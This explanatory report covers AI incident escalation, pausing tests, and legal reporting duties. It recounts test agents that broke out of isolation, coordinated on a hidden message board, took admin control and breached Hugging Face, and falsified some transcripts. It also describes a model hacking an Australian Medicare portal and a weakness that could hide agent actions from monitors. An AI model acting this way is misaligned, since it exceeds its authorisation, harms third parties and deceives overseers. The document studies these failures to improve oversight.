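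The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for the evaluation organisation METR, with six days on OpenAI's premises. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Messages per hour peaked on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

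OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were outside METR's scope, so the account of who noticed what comes only from OpenAI. That account is more believable because it is fairly unflattering to the company. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

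#### Why the earlier alerts didn't stop the tests

Detection worked on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. But because the agents were being tested on hacking, this activity must have seemed expected, even though the test did not authorise it. A written rule that any agent acting outside its assigned task is at least level 3, whatever the test, would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call.

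Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, because later runs carried it out, but it would probably have prompted a closer look. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June, and responders didn't discover this until 5 July.

The decision to resume the tests on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders knew by then that agents had taken control of the service. The responders rebuilt it and closed the known route, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for another. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at the time that the message board existed or what it meant. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June, but the information hadn't reached the people who could have kept the tests off.

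On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and the agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems in that time. Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI reported the workloads of that family of models shut down by 23 July, ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Authority to stop a system is of little use without a list of everywhere it runs. The shop would have the same trouble if it switched off the assistant on its website and forgot the copy that answers email.

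#### A limit of 30 minutes

OpenAI's monitors now send the most severe alerts to security, safety and research staff at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before this change, in June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If the new rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs should have stopped at about 12:33, before most of that day's damage.

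The rule still depends on what counts as a false alert. The June responders could have called their alert false because they knew which test had caused it. OpenAI says it is developing severity levels that define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service.

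Half an hour may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. On 11 July, the agents were sharing live credentials with each other 26 minutes after they first extracted secret data from Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, which would have left enough time. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if paged staff don't respond.

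When Anthropic's newer monitor for tests detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts someone. Acting before alerting a person is better when an agent can do harm within minutes. People still need to decide whether to stop the other runs.

Those people also need a record that the agents can't change. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from security software that monitored the network and accounts, so they didn't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves.

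### The pauses of 2026 and how they ended

The two companies paused several kinds of work in the following months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the first training pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

| What stopped | For how long | Condition for resuming |
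|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened and tested research environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: a large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Partners adopt rules on isolation, scope and live monitoring |
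| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new monitor or, for some, a manual review |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attempted break-outs by teams of agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |

Anthropic acted after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The last pause began in September, when one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

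Both companies resumed work one part at a time, as the shop does under its ladder. OpenAI examined its research workloads one by one and moved safety work to the new environments first, so it could restart the work it could protect without waiting for the rest.

The conditions for resuming work are harder to assess, because the companies describe the safeguards they added but not a result announced in advance that would have kept the work paused. After the September pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a harder route, which matters because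 the July agents were notably persistent.

Outside checks are limited as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A sounder rule would let a team resume only after someone outside it had confirmed the repair.

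### What an unnecessary stop costs

OpenAI says its new security requirements caused great cost and delay to research. It estimates that its monitoring requires about 20 per cent as much computing as the model use it monitors, compared with roughly 1 per cent for Anthropic's probe-based cascade. These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's later stages investigate whole sequences of actions.

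False alarms also affect customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its monitors may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. If the shop used such a model, a false alarm could end a refund halfway, so the shop's ladder should also specify who deals with a stop imposed by the AI company.

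The shop can weigh a stop the same way as the Cruise car's choice between standing still and pulling over. Suppose that making staff approve refunds costs £50 an hour in wages and delays, while a real fault costs £800 an hour. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, restricting refunds is worthwhile when

800 × *p* > 50,

or whenever *p* is above about 6 per cent. An alert that is right one time in seven easily passes. Switching off the whole assistant might cost £1,000 an hour in lost service, which wouldn't be worthwhile for this fault even if the alert were certain. The less a stop disrupts, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it.

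This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Suppose seven alerts each lead to half an hour of restricted refunds, and only the last is real. The six false alarms cost £150, and acting at once on the seventh alert saves £400 in wrong refunds. If the false alarms have led the supervisor to respond too late to the real one, the wrong refunds add £400 to the £150 already spent.

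OpenAI made its July safeguards deliberately cautious and then adjusted them to interrupt less, which is a reasonable order. But it hasn't published how often its monitors raise false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether staff will still take the alerts seriously in a year. The shop should record every stop and whether it was needed. If most were unnecessary, the head of operations should change the criterion in writing before the supervisors start ignoring it.

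## When must a failure be reported outside the company?

The shop brings in lawyers at the top level of its escalation ladder, partly because the law may give a company only days to report a failure to an authority. Most laws written for AI wouldn't apply to the shop, because the EU's AI Act doesn't classify a refund assistant as high-risk and the American laws cover only developers of the largest models. But if the assistant shows one customer's data to another, European and British data-protection law can require the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

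### What the laws require

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Latest deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people in several countries | 2 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| Same | Same | A death | 10 days from awareness | Same |
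| Same | Same | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same kinds of harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 10 or 15 days as above; 5 days for a breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
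| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

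Under the EU rules, a provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform in use. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, covers what providers must report and gives authorities seven days to act on a notification.

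It is unclear who must comply with Articles 72 and 73 today. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the starting date of the two articles at 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists them as already in force for AI in certain regulated products.

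But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts most systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027 at the earliest. Official guidance doesn't settle the question. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but no final version, and that the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

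Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, which are listed in the table. Companies that sign the code also commit to updating the AI Office on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks and sending a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

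California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the incidents it covers include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, so a developer can file one without a diagnosis.

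### When the clock starts

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established, through fault localisation, that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The 15-day limit for reporting starts at detection, when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

Suppose that in March 2028 an employer ranks job applicants with a tool bought from a software company, and an update makes the tool mark down people who have taken parental leave. The employer confirms the pattern on 1 March but doesn't tell the software company until 6 March. On 9 March the software company's tests show that the tool is probably responsible, so the company must report at once. It won't know until 30 March which training examples caused the problem, but the law lets it send an incomplete report on 9 March and complete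 it later.

If the tests had been slower, the latest date for reporting would have been 21 March, counting from when the software company learned of the problem, or 16 March, counting from when the employer knew. In the second case, the employer's delay would have used up a third of the time allowed.

Slow localisation may even postpone the 15-day deadline. The Act defines a serious incident as one to which an AI system has directly or indirectly led, so a company that hasn't connected the harm with its system can say it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. The draft guidance makes this argument a little harder to use. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient, for example when an AI system gets a medical analysis wrong and decisions based on that analysis lead to harm.

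When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. If a developer investigates for three weeks before determining that an incident occurred, a 72-hour limit that starts with that determination ends on day 24. A 15-day limit that starts with the first alert ends on day 15, nine days earlier.

### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action without delay. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission.

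The prohibition mentions investigations but not emergency repairs, so a provider might argue that it can roll back a faulty update before telling anyone, though relying on this argument would be unwise.

Emailing the authority takes minutes. In the meantime, the company can stop the harm by switching the tool off, which leaves the fault in place for investigators.

A sensible order is to contain the harm, save the records and versions, inform the authority and then repair. Software may delete old logs on a schedule, so someone has to suspend the deletion. A company that rents its model can't save a copy of the weights, so it has to ask the developer to keep that version. The AI Office can order companies to keep data and documents for the systems it supervises.

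### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model was researching Australian medical spending as part of an evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. At the time of the break-in it was 18 June in San Francisco and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

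| Interval (Australian dates) | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | At most 54 |
| That record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 |
| The email to the agency's confirmation of the flaw on 15 September | 5 |
| The email to the prime minister's office learning of it on 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. The government's systems did not detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why.

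The delay after 12 August was a failure of escalation. When OpenAI did write, it explained that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public interface without an account or password. It also reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. If OpenAI had sent even a brief warning on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the portal would have been offline about four weeks sooner.

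OpenAI also chose a poor channel. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. NIST's participants were unsure about the usual channel for security flaws. That channel wasn't enough here, because the agency had to fix a server and the government had to respond to an AI company whose agent had broken in. The agency was then slow to act too, rating the incident "low" in impact and planning to brief the minister's office at a regular meeting.

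OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and called its response "not good enough", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The company had already reported another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

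#### Whether any law set a limit

None of the laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to report this failure. The AI Act covers systems and models that companies supply in the EU, according to the marked-up copy published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), but this model was unreleased and the portal was in Australia. The code of practice comes closest, with its five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but OpenAI could have made the same objections to it.

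California's law was in force, and OpenAI is a Californian company. But nobody died or was injured, and nothing published about the case suggests a risk large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. Any report under that law would have gone to California's emergency office, not to Australia. New York's law, which covers similar incidents, had not yet taken effect. According to the briefing for the Australian minister, the breach had no regulatory implications in Australia.

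If these deadlines had applied, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the code and 27 August in California, and it would have missed all three. The gap in the law therefore lies more in the definition of an incident than in the deadlines. These laws mostly require a report only after severe harm, but the owner of a hacked server needs to know before any harm occurs.

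OpenAI's voluntary rules have a similar gap. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes a September 2026 framework under which the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The framework sets no timetable for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party. A case like Medicare would therefore have no deadline, although Kwon has since promised to notify those affected immediately.

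### Who sees the failure and who can explain it

OpenAI ran the agent that broke into the portal, so it held most of the evidence. When one company develops a model and another deploys it, each holds part of the evidence. The shop sees the wrong refund, the customer's complaint and the record of what each tool did. Only the AI company can examine the weights, the servers and recent changes to either. The shop may therefore know for weeks about a failure that only the AI company could explain, without the AI company knowing it happened.

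The law partly closes this gap for high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. The law firm Freshfields explains that the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. An employer could then have to report on a tool it can't inspect, so its first report would cover little more than what went wrong and when. The Omnibus postponed this duty, among other rules.

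The Act also requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply the system's parts, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking that rule. The rule doesn't apply to the shop, but the shop could put the same terms in its contract.

- The shop should send the exact input and reply, the time, the request's identification number, the model version, and what happened as a result. It should remove customers' names but keep a code that links messages from the same person.
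- The AI company should say what it changed around that time, whether other customers report the same failure, and when it has repaired the fault.
- Each should name a person whom the other can reach at any hour, and agree how long to keep the records.

The AI company also needs to send warnings without waiting for a complaint. When Anthropic misrouted some requests in 2025, a business using the API couldn't have known which of its customers had received the worse answers, because only Anthropic's routing records could show that.

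### Objections to early reporting

Developers' main objection is that an early report may be wrong. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane says the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He adds that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. Singapore has asked the major AI firms to provide details immediately. False warnings do take up time and staff, since Services Australia needed five days and specialist testers to check a true one. But a two-stage report meets most of this objection, because the company can use the first message to say what it suspects, how sure it is and what the recipient could switch off.

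Lehane says the review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered 50 petabytes of data. That volume helps explain why OpenAI took until August to find the breach, but not why it then waited another month to report it. Lehane accepts that the company should have been much faster.

Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. This is a good argument against immediate publication, but a report to an authority can stay confidential. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law for this purpose. In the Medicare case, Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent.

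The complaint that the thresholds are vague is harder to answer. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) says it is difficult to judge uniformly what counts as serious, and two years later the Commission still hadn't finished its guidance. Vague thresholds also let companies decide in their own favour. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and that the company didn't disclose this because it didn't consider it a security incident.

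A clearer trigger would be any unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whatever the damage. A company can usually confirm the access from its logs before it knows why the agent did it. OpenAI now supports mandatory reporting, and the Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027, so such a rule may have a chance of becoming law there.
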